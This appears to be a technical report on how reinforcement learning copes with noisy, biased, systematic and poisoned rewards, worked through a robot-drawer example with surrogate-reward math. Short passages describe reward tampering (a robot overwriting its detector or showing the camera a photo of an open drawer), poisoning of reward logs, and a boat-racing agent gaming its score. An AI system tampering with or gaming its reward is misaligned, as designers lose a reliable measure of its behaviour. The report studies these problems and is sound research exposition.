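# Robustness of reinforcement learning to corrupted and noisy rewards, and what it means for robot safety

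## How errors enter a robot's reward signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it learns to favour actions that bring more reward. The method suits robots because engineers can often recognise a finished task without being able to write down the motions that achieve it. However, the reward usually comes from a sensor, an image classifier or a person, and all of these make mistakes. Researchers who work on corrupted and noisy rewards study how such mistakes affect the behaviour a robot learns, and when a learning method can correct for them.

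### A robot that learns to open a drawer

A robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet with several drawers. In *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Asayesh, Darani and colleagues (2026) trained a real Franka arm on nearly this task, and it earned no reward for opening the wrong drawer. Guided by ten human demonstrations, the arm learned the task in about 7,000 time steps. In the simpler example used here, a detector processes a camera image at the end of each attempt and outputs 1 if the middle drawer is fully open and 0 otherwise.

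At each time step the robot is in some *state*, which includes its joint angles, the positions of the drawers and anything else that affects what happens next. It takes an *action*, such as a small movement of the gripper, and enters a new state. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose each action. A *Markov decision process* describes all this mathematically, using a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

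The robot tries to maximise its *return*, the total reward it collects over an attempt, with later rewards usually discounted:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as about 0.61 if it arrives on the fiftieth step and about 0.37 if it arrives on the hundredth, so the robot gets a higher return by opening the drawer sooner. The *value function* V(s) is the robot's average return when it starts in state s and follows its policy.

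Most learning algorithms estimate this function from experience. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the simplest rule for doing so, which runs after every single step:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[\,\underbrace{R_{t+1}}_{\text{reward enters here}} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,]$$

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and one based on slightly more information. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves toward the new one. Suppose the drawer is almost open, the current estimate for that state is 0.50, and α is 0.1. The next movement opens the drawer fully and ends the attempt. If the detector outputs 1, the error is +0.50 and the estimate rises to 0.55. If the detector misses the open drawer and outputs 0, the error is −0.50 and the estimate falls to 0.45, although the robot did the same thing.

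The next time the arm reaches the almost-open state from an earlier one, the update for the earlier state uses 0.45 instead of the correct 0.55, and the error then spreads to the states before it.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy network directly. They raise the probability of actions that led to a higher return than the value function predicted and lower the probability of the others. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, also limits each update so that the new policy stays close to the old one.

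### True reward and observed reward

In both families of methods, the symbol R stands for a number that some device or person supplied. The *true reward* is the reward the designers intend the robot to earn, whether or not anything measures it correctly. The *observed reward* is the number the learning algorithm receives. *Reward corruption* is any difference between the two, whatever its cause. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models corruption with a function for each state that turns the true reward into the observed one. The robot can trust the observed reward in states where that function leaves the reward unchanged, but it can't identify those states from the observed reward alone.

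A robot's reward for a physical task can come from a sensor that tracks the thing it should move. In examples from *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), an inertial sensor measured the angles of a door and its handle while a robot learned to open the door, and a motion-capture system measured how fast a four-legged robot walked. Sensors also respond to conditions they aren't meant to measure, and *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) gives temperature and lighting as examples. Hardware and software faults can also corrupt the reward. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that steps into the shower, where the water short-circuits its reward sensor or triggers a buffer overflow, and the observed reward jumps to its maximum and stays there.

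Fitting sensors to every door and drawer is also laborious, which is one reason researchers turned to cameras. *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2016) describes a robot that learned to open a door using a reward computed by a neural network trained on videos of doors opening. For comparison, the study trained a second policy on readings from an inertial sensor in the door handle, which it treated as the ground truth. The robot learned to open the door consistently with either reward.

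Learned success detectors are now routine. In *PAKT* (2026), a study of robot assembly, a separate classifier for each of four tasks takes wrist-camera images and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Raising this threshold leaves more genuine successes unrewarded, while lowering it lets through more *false positives*, which are failures that the detector scores as successes.

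Wang and colleagues point out that human instructors can give a robot drastically different feedback for the same behaviour. A tired or distracted instructor may give none. In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) simulated such an instructor by deleting rewards at random.

Finally, an outsider or the robot itself may tamper with the reward. An outsider with access to the sensor could reverse its output, so that a closed drawer earns 1 and an open one earns 0. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between a robot changing the program that computes the reward and changing the information that reaches that program. The drawer robot could do the first by overwriting the detector's code and the second by holding a photograph of an open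 drawer in front of the camera.

### Four kinds of reward error

The harm that a faulty reward does depends less on the hardware behind it than on the pattern of its errors over many attempts.

**Zero-mean noise** is random reward error that averages to zero in every situation. Suppose a distance sensor replaces the camera, and the reward is how far the drawer is open as a fraction of its full travel. When the drawer is half open, the true reward is 0.50, and four readings of 0.46, 0.53, 0.51 and 0.50 average to that value. Errors that cancel only across different situations don't qualify. A sensor that reads 0.1 too high when the drawer is nearly shut and 0.1 too low when it is nearly fully open may have an average error of zero over the whole range, but averaging repeated readings at either end won't give the right value.

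A yes-or-no detector cannot produce zero-mean noise. Errors when the drawer is open can only replace a 1 with a 0, which lowers the average reward for that state, while errors when it is shut can only replace a 0 with a 1, which raises the average.

**Biased random error** is random error whose average is not zero. If the camera detector misses 20% of successes and reports a success after 5% of failures, a hundred successful openings earn a total reward of about 80 instead of 100, and a hundred failures earn about 5 instead of 0. More attempts don't remove this error, because the average rewards only get closer to 0.80 and 0.05. Engineers describe such a detector by its sensitivity, the probability that it detects an event that happened (0.80 here), and its specificity, the probability that it reports nothing when nothing happened (0.95). *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy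 Environments* (2026) models a robot's event sensors with these two numbers and holds them constant.

**Systematic error** recurs in the same situations, so repeating the measurement does not reveal it. Suppose the detector cannot tell the upper drawer from the middle one. If the robot opens the upper drawer fifty times when the task is to open the middle one, the observed reward is 1 every time, while the true reward is 0. Real reward models can come close to this. In a drawer task in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the success test of one camera-based reward model passed 89% of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer, but only 73% of those that opened the right one.

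**Reward poisoning** is the deliberate alteration of the rewards used to train a policy. Suppose the robot learns from a log of 1,000 attempts to open a drawer, and an intruder changes the reward from 0 to 1 for 20 attempts in which the gripper hit the front of the cabinet and the drawer stayed shut. This corrupts only 2% of the log, but the intruder chose which attempts to corrupt. Only its cause distinguishes poisoning from the other kinds of error, because an attacker can imitate random noise or corrupt the reward in the same situation every time.

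The border between biased random error and systematic error depends on how finely one describes the situation. If low sun blinds the camera for one working hour in five, and the detector misses every success during that hour and none at other times, its miss rate over the day is 20%. The error looks random in the daily figure, but sorting the attempts by hour shows that every miss happens when the sun is low. This matters for corrections such as the one Wang and colleagues developed, which in its basic form assumes that the error rates are the same in every state. A correction for 20% misses would be wrong at every hour here, because the actual miss rate is always either 0% or 100%.

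### Random outcomes, noisy observations and badly chosen goals

A reward can vary from one attempt to the next and still be correct. If the drawer's runner sticks, so that the same pull opens it only 80 times in 100, a perfect detector will log 80 ones and 20 zeros. If the runner is smooth and the pull works every time, but the detector misses one success in five, the log will look the same. Romoff and colleagues would call the first reward stochastic and the second corrupted.

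What the robot should learn depends on whether the runner is sticking or the detector is faulty. If the runner is sticking, 0.80 is the right value for that pull, and the robot should look for a better pull. If the detector is faulty, the pull needs no improvement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reward data alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so their procedure for estimating a detector's error rates applies only where the true reward for each state and action is fixed. It does not cover a robot whose drawer sometimes sticks, unless the state records that the runner has stuck.

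Errors in what the robot perceives are separate from errors in its reward. If the camera that guides the gripper is out of focus, the arm may miss the handle, but a reward of 0 for the failed attempt is correct. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) disturb the observed state and the observed reward separately in their robust learning benchmark, *Robust Gymnasium*. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, also treat the observation and reward mechanisms as different components of the problem, and they warn that good performance after a change in one component does not establish robustness to changes in others. A policy that performs well on blurred images may therefore still learn the wrong thing from a biased reward detector.

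On a real robot, a single fault can corrupt both the reward and the state. In the door-opening comparison from 2016, the inertial sensor in the handle supplied the reward and part of the state for the baseline policy, so a fault in that sensor would have corrupted both.

Researchers disagree about whether the third case counts as reward corruption. Suppose the detector works flawlessly and the rule is "1 if the drawer is fully open". The arm learns to yank so hard that the drawer leaves its runners and lands on the floor, which still satisfies the rule. The error is in the rule, which left out something the designers cared about. Everitt and colleagues count this as corruption. In their example, a program playing a boat-racing game found that it could score more points by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets than by finishing the race. They take the true reward to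 depend on the result of the race, and the points to be a corrupted version of it. Romoff and colleagues also list a misspecified goal among the causes of corruption.

Other researchers define reward errors more narrowly. Gu and colleagues treat the reward that the environment computes as the real one, and their disturbances are changes to that number before it reaches the robot. Under that definition, the boat's points are correct. The 2019 work on tampering uses the term "reward tampering" more narrowly still, to mean only improper influence on the process that produces the reward, which excludes gaming a reward function.

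The disagreement is about what counts as the true reward. This report takes it to be what the designers meant, so a badly chosen goal corrupts the reward just as other faults do, but it needs a different repair. Averaging many readings or correcting for a known miss rate can at best recover the rule as written, and in the case of the drawer on the floor, the written rule is the problem.

### What "robust" can mean

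Papers on this subject often describe a method as "robust", but the word has several meanings. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) collects definitions from the literature. Most of them concern uncertainty about how the world responds to the robot's actions, for example when friction or an object's weight changes, and do not mention the reward. The paper proposes a wider definition that covers all the information the robot receives. For corrupted rewards, four guarantees recur, and a method may offer one without the others.

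The most ambitious guarantee is that learning still reaches the policy that earns the most true reward. Wang and colleagues prove that if the detector's error rates are known, their algorithm converges to this policy even though it never receives an uncorrupted reward. However, convergence is guaranteed only in the long run, and a robot whose gripper wears out after 50,000 attempts may not reach the best policy before then.

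Hence the interest in a bound on the extra data that the errors cost. For a yes-or-no detector with miss rate e₊ and false-alarm rate e₋, the guarantee of Wang and colleagues requires more data by a factor that grows as

$$\frac{1}{(1 - e_+ - e_-)^2}$$

For the drawer detector, with rates of 0.20 and 0.05, this is about 1.8. If both rates were 0.40, it would be 25. It grows without limit as the sum of the rates approaches 1, because at a sum of 1 the detector's output is unrelated to what happened to the drawer.

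A different promise limits how much the robot can lose. *Regret* is the true reward lost in comparison with the best policy:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} G(\pi') - G(\pi)$$

where G is now the expected total of true reward under a policy. If the best possible policy opens the drawer in 95 of 100 attempts and the robot's policy opens it in 60, the regret over those attempts is 35, no matter what the detector reported. *Worst-case regret* is the largest regret that could arise in any of the environments the designers consider possible. If they know only that the detector confuses the middle drawer with one of its neighbours, they would calculate the regret for each neighbour and take the higher figure.

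Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound of this type for problems with a finite list of states. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret over T attempts is at most

$$\min\{1/\Delta,\ \sqrt{T}\} + C$$

where Δ is the gap in reward between the best and the second-best policy and C is the total amount of corruption over all attempts. Their algorithm does not need to know C in advance. Over 10,000 attempts the first term is at most 100, and an intruder who causes 50 units of corruption adds about 50 more, which is a small loss. The bound is much less comforting when the errors never stop. If the detector is wrong in a fixed share of attempts, C grows in step with T, and the guarantee then allows the robot to lose something on every attempt for as long as it runs.

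The last guarantee is a certificate, a lower limit on performance computed for one particular policy. *COPA* (2022) calculates this limit for policies trained on stored data, a bounded amount of which an attacker may have altered. If no data has been altered, the limit is the reward the policy earns. *COPA* then considers gradually larger attacks, up to a preset size. For each size, it finds the actions the policy could have been led to choose, traces every resulting course of events and takes the lowest total reward among them as the limit.

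A certificate is useful only when the lower limit it guarantees is high, since a limit of zero successes would be valid for any drawer robot, however bad its policy. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives a limit from the poisoned rewards themselves. Under its assumptions about the attack, the defended policy never scores higher on the poisoned rewards than on the true ones. An engineer who has only the poisoned log can therefore calculate a score that the policy will at least match on the true rewards, provided the defence did not underestimate the attacker.

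## Noise that averages out

Zero-mean reward noise does not change which policy is best. A policy's average return is the sum of the average rewards at each step, so errors that average to zero in every situation drop out of the sum. A robot with unlimited time to learn could therefore ignore the noise, but real robots have limited time, and averaging out the noise can take most of it.

### What noise costs in attempts

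Suppose the robot can pull the drawer with either of two grips. Their true rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, and the sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. With a perfect sensor, one trial of each grip would show which is better. With the noisy one, the robot has to compare averages. After n trials of each grip, the difference between the two averages has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of √(2/n). The true gap of 0.1 equals two standard errors when

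$$0.1 = 2\sqrt{2/n}, \quad \text{so } n = 800$$

Even after 800 trials of each grip, the worse one has about a 2% chance of showing the higher average. After only 50 trials of each, the chance is 31%. If one attempt takes 30 seconds, the 1,600 attempts needed to compare just two grips take more than 13 hours. The number of trials needed also rises steeply as the options get closer. With a gap of 0.01, the robot would need 80,000 trials of each.

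Policy-gradient methods have the same problem. They use a batch of attempts to estimate the direction in which to adjust the policy network. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, analysed REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods. They proved that zero-mean noise leaves the estimated direction correct on average and increases its variance by at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2 H W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}$$

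Here σ² is the variance of the noise, H is the number of steps in an attempt, K is the number of attempts in the batch, and W² measures how strongly the policy's action probabilities respond to changes in the network. Doubling the batch halves the limit. A discount rate of 0.99 multiplies the limit by 10,000, although the actual increase may be much smaller. The proof assumes that the errors are independent of one another and of what the robot has done, which isn't true of a sensor that drifts slowly during the day.

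The result also helps designers decide how much to pay for less noisy rewards, which they can often get by, for instance, asking several people to score each attempt. Timor and colleagues show that, for a fixed scoring budget, the best choice minimises the cost of scoring an attempt multiplied by the noise variance at that cost. If doubling the spending per attempt halves the variance, as it does when designers average the scores of independent raters, then buying better scores and running more attempts work equally well. If some noise remains however much they pay, they should buy the cheapest scores and run more attempts. However, this calculation counts only the cost of the scores. On a real robot, every extra attempt also takes time and wears the hardware, which favours fewer attempts with better scores.

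### How noise moves through value estimates

Methods that learn a value function add reward noise to their estimates at every update. In the temporal-difference update, a reward error ε shifts the estimate by an extra αε, where α is the step size. The effect of each error fades, but with a fixed step size, new errors keep the estimate fluctuating. In the state just before the attempt ends, where no later value enters the update, the estimate fluctuates with variance ασ²/(2 − α). With α = 0.1 and σ = 1, the standard deviation is 0.23, more than twice the gap between the two grips. Reducing α to 0.01 lowers the standard deviation to 0.07, but the estimate then takes about ten times as many updates to move the same distance. The fluctuations also spread to earlier states.

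Q-learning, another widely used method, adds a further problem. It estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and moves that estimate toward the target

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a)$$

The maximum selects the action with the highest estimate, which is often the highest because its error happened to be positive. The selected estimate is therefore too high on average, even if the errors in the individual estimates average to zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives a simple example in which all actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1. With m actions, the expected overestimate is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

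The overestimates differ between states and actions, and the updates pass them on, so the robot can come to prefer the wrong actions. If every value were too high by the same amount, it would still choose the right ones. *Double Q-learning* reduces the problem by keeping two sets of estimates that learn from different experience. One set selects the action and the other estimates its value. An overestimate in the first set does not inflate the target, because the second set is unlikely to contain the same error.

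Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on Atari games by comparing the values a network predicted with the returns its policy earned. The standard deep Q-network (DQN) consistently overestimated its returns, and in two games where this was extreme, its scores dropped when the overestimation began. A double version of DQN predicted returns much more accurately and scored far higher on several games. The games were deterministic, so noisy rewards did not cause the overestimation. But any source of error in the value estimates is enough to cause it, including reward noise.

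Double DQN's second set of estimates is a delayed copy of the first, so the two share some errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as partial. Double Q-learning also tends to underestimate slightly, and *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) raises the concern that the method can get stuck on wrong values.

PPO takes no maximum over estimated action values, so its main difficulty with zero-mean noise is the added variance.

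### Learning to predict the reward

In 2018 Romoff and colleagues proposed a direct way to reduce that variance. They trained a separate network, the reward estimator R̂, to predict the reward, and the value function then learned from the prediction instead of the noisy reading. The estimator minimises the average squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_t - \hat R(s_t))^2\big]$$

and the value function minimises

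$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R(s_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t))^2\big]$$

A network that minimises squared error learns the average reading in each situation, and under zero-mean noise that average is the true reward.

The benefit is easiest to calculate for a short list of states, where the estimator can simply be the mean of N past readings. The variance of the original target is

$$\text{var}[r] + \text{var}[\gamma V'] + 2\,\text{cov}[r, \gamma V']$$

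where V′ is the estimated value of the next state. Using the mean of N readings divides the reward variance and the covariance by N, so the total variance changes by

$$-\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)\big(\text{var}[r] + 2\,\text{cov}[r, \gamma V']\big)$$

With 25 readings, the reward variance falls to 4% of its original size. The total variance falls as long as var[r] is greater than −2 cov[r, γV′]. When the reward depends only on the current state and action, the covariance is zero and this condition always holds. It can fail if high immediate rewards tend to lead to bad next states, for example if the pulls that happen to open the drawer furthest also loosen the robot's grip. Independent sensor noise raises var[r] without changing the covariance, so it makes the condition easier to meet.

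Romoff and colleagues tested the estimator in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a running "half-cheetah" and an arm that reaches for a target. They trained each policy with PPO for 1 million steps on each of 10 random seeds. The baselines were ordinary PPO and a version whose value network also learned to predict rewards. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to every reward, the estimator beat the better baseline by an average of 176%. Without noise, it did 8% worse.

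The estimator may hurt performance without noise because it makes its own errors. On the reaching task, its mean squared error stayed between 0.024 and 0.028 at every level of Gaussian noise. At the highest level, the noise contributes an error of 0.16, so replacing the readings with estimates reduces the error, but with a perfect sensor the estimator only adds error. The estimator's inputs also matter. The reaching task penalizes the robot for the force it uses, and an estimator that received only the state, without the action, ended with a return of about −100 in the noise-free test, against −6.5 for ordinary PPO.

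The percentages need some care. Romoff and colleagues calculated each gain as

$$\frac{\text{return with estimator} - \text{return of best baseline}}{|\text{return of best baseline} - \text{return of random policy}|}$$

The denominator is the progress the baseline made beyond acting at random. When noise has wrecked the baseline, the denominator is small and a moderate improvement becomes an enormous percentage. The returns themselves are easier to interpret:

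| Task | Random policy | Best baseline, no noise | Best baseline, noise of 0.4 | Estimator, noise of 0.4 | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 17 | 1,992 | 1,188 | 1,580 | 33% |
| Walker | 2 | 2,672 | 400 | 1,000 | 151% |
| Reaching arm | −43 | −6.4 | −29.1 | −25.7 | 25% |
| Half-cheetah | −272 | 1,463 | −131 | 563 | 494% |

The estimator helped on all four tasks, but it did not on any of them restore the return that PPO reached without noise. Leaving out the half-cheetah lowers the average gain from 176% to 70%.

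The same effect is much stronger in a test that replaced a share of the rewards with random numbers between −1 and 1. With 40% of rewards replaced, the average gain was 557%, mostly because the half-cheetah task gained 2,044%. The other three tasks gained 62% on average. The best baseline on the half-cheetah finished at −305, slightly worse than random behaviour at −272, so the formula divided an improvement of 673 points by the 33-point gap between those two scores.

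This replacement test also looks harsher than it is. The random numbers average to zero, so if the true reward is r, the average observed reward is

$$0.6 \times r + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6\,r$$

Every policy's average return shrinks to 60% of its true value, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Romoff and colleagues make this argument about their third test, in which they replaced rewards with zero, and it also applies here. So none of their tests includes an error that changes which policy is best.

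If the random numbers in the test had ranged from 0 to 1, the average observed reward would have been 0.6r + 0.2, and the robot would have collected an extra 0.2 per step whatever it did. A robot that earns 1 for opening a drawer, after which the attempt ends, would then earn more by leaving the drawer shut and continuing to collect the extra reward. A reward estimator would not help, because it would learn the shifted average accurately. Undoing the shift requires some knowledge of the errors, such as the error rates that Wang and colleagues use to calculate corrected, or "surrogate", rewards.

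### Rare but enormous errors

The calculations so far assume that the noise has a finite variance. Some sensors make small errors most of the time and enormous ones occasionally, a pattern that statisticians call *heavy-tailed*. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhuang and Sui, 2021) lists localisation errors and image noise among the examples. In extreme cases the variance is infinite, so dividing it by N still leaves it infinite, and one bad reading can outweigh thousands of good ones.

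Extreme readings have less effect on two other kinds of average. The *median of means* splits the readings into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the results. Suppose the drawer is half open and the sensor takes nine readings, eight of them close to 0.50 and one of 45.5. Split into three groups of three, the readings might average 0.49, 0.51 and 15.5. The plain average of all nine is 5.5, while the median of the group averages is 0.51. The *truncated mean* replaces any reading beyond a threshold with zero. The threshold rises as readings accumulate, so the method discards a smaller share of them.

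These methods help most when the robot needs to be confident in its estimates. Zhuang and Sui measure the tail's weight with a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means finite variance and lower values mean heavier tails. Suppose this number is 0.5 and an engineer wants to cut the chance of a badly wrong estimate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The guaranteed margin of error becomes about 22 times as wide with the plain average, but only about a quarter wider with either robust average. Whatever the method, heavy-tailed noise still requires more readings. At the same tail weight, halving the error takes eight times as many, compared with four times under ordinary noise.

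Only truncation fits easily into Q-learning, because the median of means would have to reprocess all past readings at every step. Zhuang and Sui tested truncation on MountainCar, a simulated task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, and added symmetric heavy-tailed noise to the rewards. Over 24 seeds, a deep Q-network that truncated rewards using a rising threshold quickly reached a near-optimal policy. The same network got stuck in worse policies with raw rewards or rewards clipped to a fixed range of −5 to 5. The method requires assuming in advance how heavy the tail is, and Zhuang and Sui tuned the threshold for the task.

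Extreme values can disrupt learning even when the sensor works perfectly. In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026), researchers trained controllers for a Franka arm and a two-link pendulum with a reward that penalised speed. Rare moments of high speed had an outsized influence on the value function, because training on squared errors gives large errors the most weight. Capping the speed penalty restored much of the performance where training on the uncapped reward had failed.

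Another option is to limit the update instead of the reward. Kobayashi (2026), in *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error*, derives a learning rule whose updates shrink to zero when the temporal-difference error is very large, on the grounds that such an error is probably noise. In simulated tasks, agents using the rule learned stably from noisy rewards.

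All of these methods treat extreme values as suspect, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose a sensor reads 0.1 too low in 99 readings out of 100 and 9.9 too high in the other. Its errors average to zero, but a method that discards the high reading gives an estimate 0.1 too low. According to *Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026), a study of clipping in the optimisation methods that train neural networks, a fixed limit can shift the result in this way when the noise is asymmetric, and clipping need not help when the tails are lighter. A robot's first success can also look like an outlier. If opening the drawer earns 100 and everything else earns about 0, a low threshold would remove the only reward for success.

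### Noise added on purpose

Since zero-mean noise leaves the best policy unchanged, designers can also add it deliberately. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used it to help robots explore. When a robot earns a reward only for finishing the task, it may receive only zeros for thousands of attempts and start repeating the same few movements. Random rewards push the policy in different directions, so the robot tries more things. The researchers reduced the noise steadily to zero during training, and removing it over the first 30% of training worked well on all their tasks.

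Ma and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated tasks with five seeds each. In one, a robot arm earned a reward only when it pushed a block to a target. Ordinary PPO and soft actor-critic, another common algorithm, ended with an average return of 0. With added noise, PPO reached 40 and soft actor-critic reached 76. Methods that reward a robot for reaching unfamiliar states often learned faster, but they need extra computation. The researchers also acknowledge that their method struggles when rewards are extremely rare.

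This is consistent with the damage that Romoff and colleagues measured. Their noise continued at full strength for all 1 million steps, while the exploration noise disappeared early enough for the policy to learn from the real reward.

Noise is harmless in the long run only if the error is new each time. In *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization*, Kim, Ki and colleagues (2026) used a toy problem to separate new errors from fixed ones. An action is a point on a plane, and the reward has eight peaks arranged in a circle, four of them higher than the others. In one version, every reward reading includes a new random error. With noise of 0.2 and 0.3, on rewards that range from 0 to 1, the policy chose largely the same actions as it did without noise.

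In the other version, the researchers added a fixed bump to the reward at the centre of the circle, where the true reward is close to zero. The bump is identical in every reading. If it is tall enough, the centre has the highest observed reward, and further readings only confirm it. Timor and colleagues prove the general point for REINFORCE. With a fixed reward error, the expected squared error in the estimated direction is

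$$\frac{\text{variance of one attempt's estimate}}{K} + \|\nabla B\|^2$$

where B is the total reward error that the policy collects on average and ∇B is the direction in which that total grows fastest. More attempts shrink only the first term. The second is zero if the policy collects the same error however it changes, and otherwise it stays the same size after a million attempts.

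## Random errors that shift the average reward

An engineer who knows how often a detector makes each kind of error can undo the shift in the average reward with a little algebra. Suppose the camera detector misses 20% of successful openings and reports a success after 10% of failures. Its *confusion matrix* sets out these probabilities, with a row for each true reward and a column for each observed one:

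| | Observed 1 | Observed 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| True 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Successes earn 0.8 on average instead of 1, and failures earn 0.1 instead of 0.

### Surrogate rewards

The correction that Wang and colleagues proposed leaves the detector alone and changes what the robot receives for each output. Let x be the payment when the detector reports a success and y the payment when it reports a failure. The averages come out right if

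$$0.8x + 0.2y = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.1x + 0.9y = 0$$

The second equation gives x = −9y, and putting this into the first gives −7y = 1. So y is −0.143 and x is 1.286. These two numbers are the *surrogate rewards*. A real success now earns 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 on average, and a real failure earns 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. For any two reward levels r₊ and r₋, with miss rate e₊ and false-alarm rate e₋, the same steps give

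$$\hat r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(1-e_-)\,r_+ - e_+\,r_-}{1-e_+-e_-} & \text{if the detector reports } r_+ \\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-e_+)\,r_- - e_-\,r_+}{1-e_+-e_-} & \text{if it reports } r_- \end{cases}$$

With more levels there is one equation for each. If R lists the true rewards and R̂ the surrogates, the equations together say that CR̂ = R, so

$$\hat R = C^{-1} R$$

Suppose the detector can report that the drawer is shut (0), half open (0.5) or fully open (1). It always recognises a shut drawer. It mistakes a half-open drawer for a fully open one 45% of the time, and a fully open drawer for a shut one 30% of the time, perhaps because the drawer front has left the picture. In the order shut, half open, fully open, the matrix is

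$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.55 & 0.45 \\ 0.3 & 0 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the surrogates are 0, −0.26 and 1.43. It seems odd to penalise the robot for a reading of "half open". But a half-open drawer also earns 1.43 in 45% of readings, and the two payments average 0.5.

For rewards on a continuous scale, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat each interval as a level. Narrower intervals lose less detail but require a bigger matrix. The correction works only if the errors follow such a matrix. Because of this restriction, the impossibility theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved for errors of any form does not apply.

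### What the correction costs

Surrogate rewards vary more than the true ones. After a real success, the robot receives either 1.286 or −0.143, whereas a perfect detector would give it 1 every time. The spread grows quickly as the detector gets worse. When both error rates are 0.45, the surrogate rewards are 5.5 and −4.5, and the robot needs a great many attempts before they average close to 1 after successes and 0 after failures.

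Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the data this takes. To come within ε of the best achievable values, with a chance of failure of at most δ, their version of Q-learning needs a number of samples of the order of

$$\frac{|S||A|\,T}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^2 \det(C)^2}\,\log\frac{|S||A|\,T}{\delta}$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and T is the number of learning rounds. The detector enters only through the determinant of C. For two levels the determinant is 1 − e₊ − e₋, which gives the factor stated earlier for a yes-or-no detector. For the three-level detector it is 0.385, and the limit grows nearly sevenfold. A matrix with a determinant of zero has no inverse, and then no surrogate rewards exist.

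The formula is an upper limit, and with many levels it can be far too high. Suppose there are 17 levels, and the detector reports the right one 80% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to report any of the others. The determinant is then about 0.02, which multiplies the limit by about 2,100. Yet the surrogates for this matrix are only the original levels spread 1.27 times as far apart. The proof also assumes the algorithm can sample any action in any state at any time, which a real robot can't do.

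A detector that is wrong 70% of the time can be as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, if the engineer knows the error rate. With both error rates at 0.7, the determinant is −0.4, and the formula assigns a reward of −0.75 to a reported success and 1.75 to a reported failure.

### When the robot can ignore the bias

With two levels, 1 and 0, and the same error rates everywhere, the average observed reward is

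$$(1 - e_+ - e_-)\,r + e_-$$

where r is the true reward. For the first detector this is 0.7r + 0.1, a rising straight line. If every attempt contains the same number of readings H, a policy with a true total of G collects 0.7G + 0.1H on average. The last term is the same for every policy, so the ranking survives. A policy that opens the drawer in 95% of attempts earns an observed average of 0.765, and one that opens it in 60% earns 0.52. The gap has shrunk from 0.35 to 0.245, so the robot needs more attempts to see it, but it will still learn the right thing from the uncorrected rewards.

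In this case the correction adds no information either. The surrogate reward is the observed reward minus 0.1, divided by 0.7, so the noise grows by the same factor as the gap between success and failure. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Architecture for Perturbed-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an increasing linear distortion leaves the best policy unchanged. They also write that confusion-matrix errors do change it, but that is true only when one of three further conditions holds.

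Random errors can favor the wrong policy when attempts can end early. Suppose the detector checks the drawer after every movement, and the attempt ends when the drawer is really open or after 20 movements. A policy that opens the drawer on the fifth movement collects, on average, 4 × 0.1 from false alarms and 0.8 for the opening, a total of 1.2. A policy that never touches the drawer collects 20 × 0.1 = 2. With the surrogate rewards, the average totals are 1 and 0, as they would be without errors.

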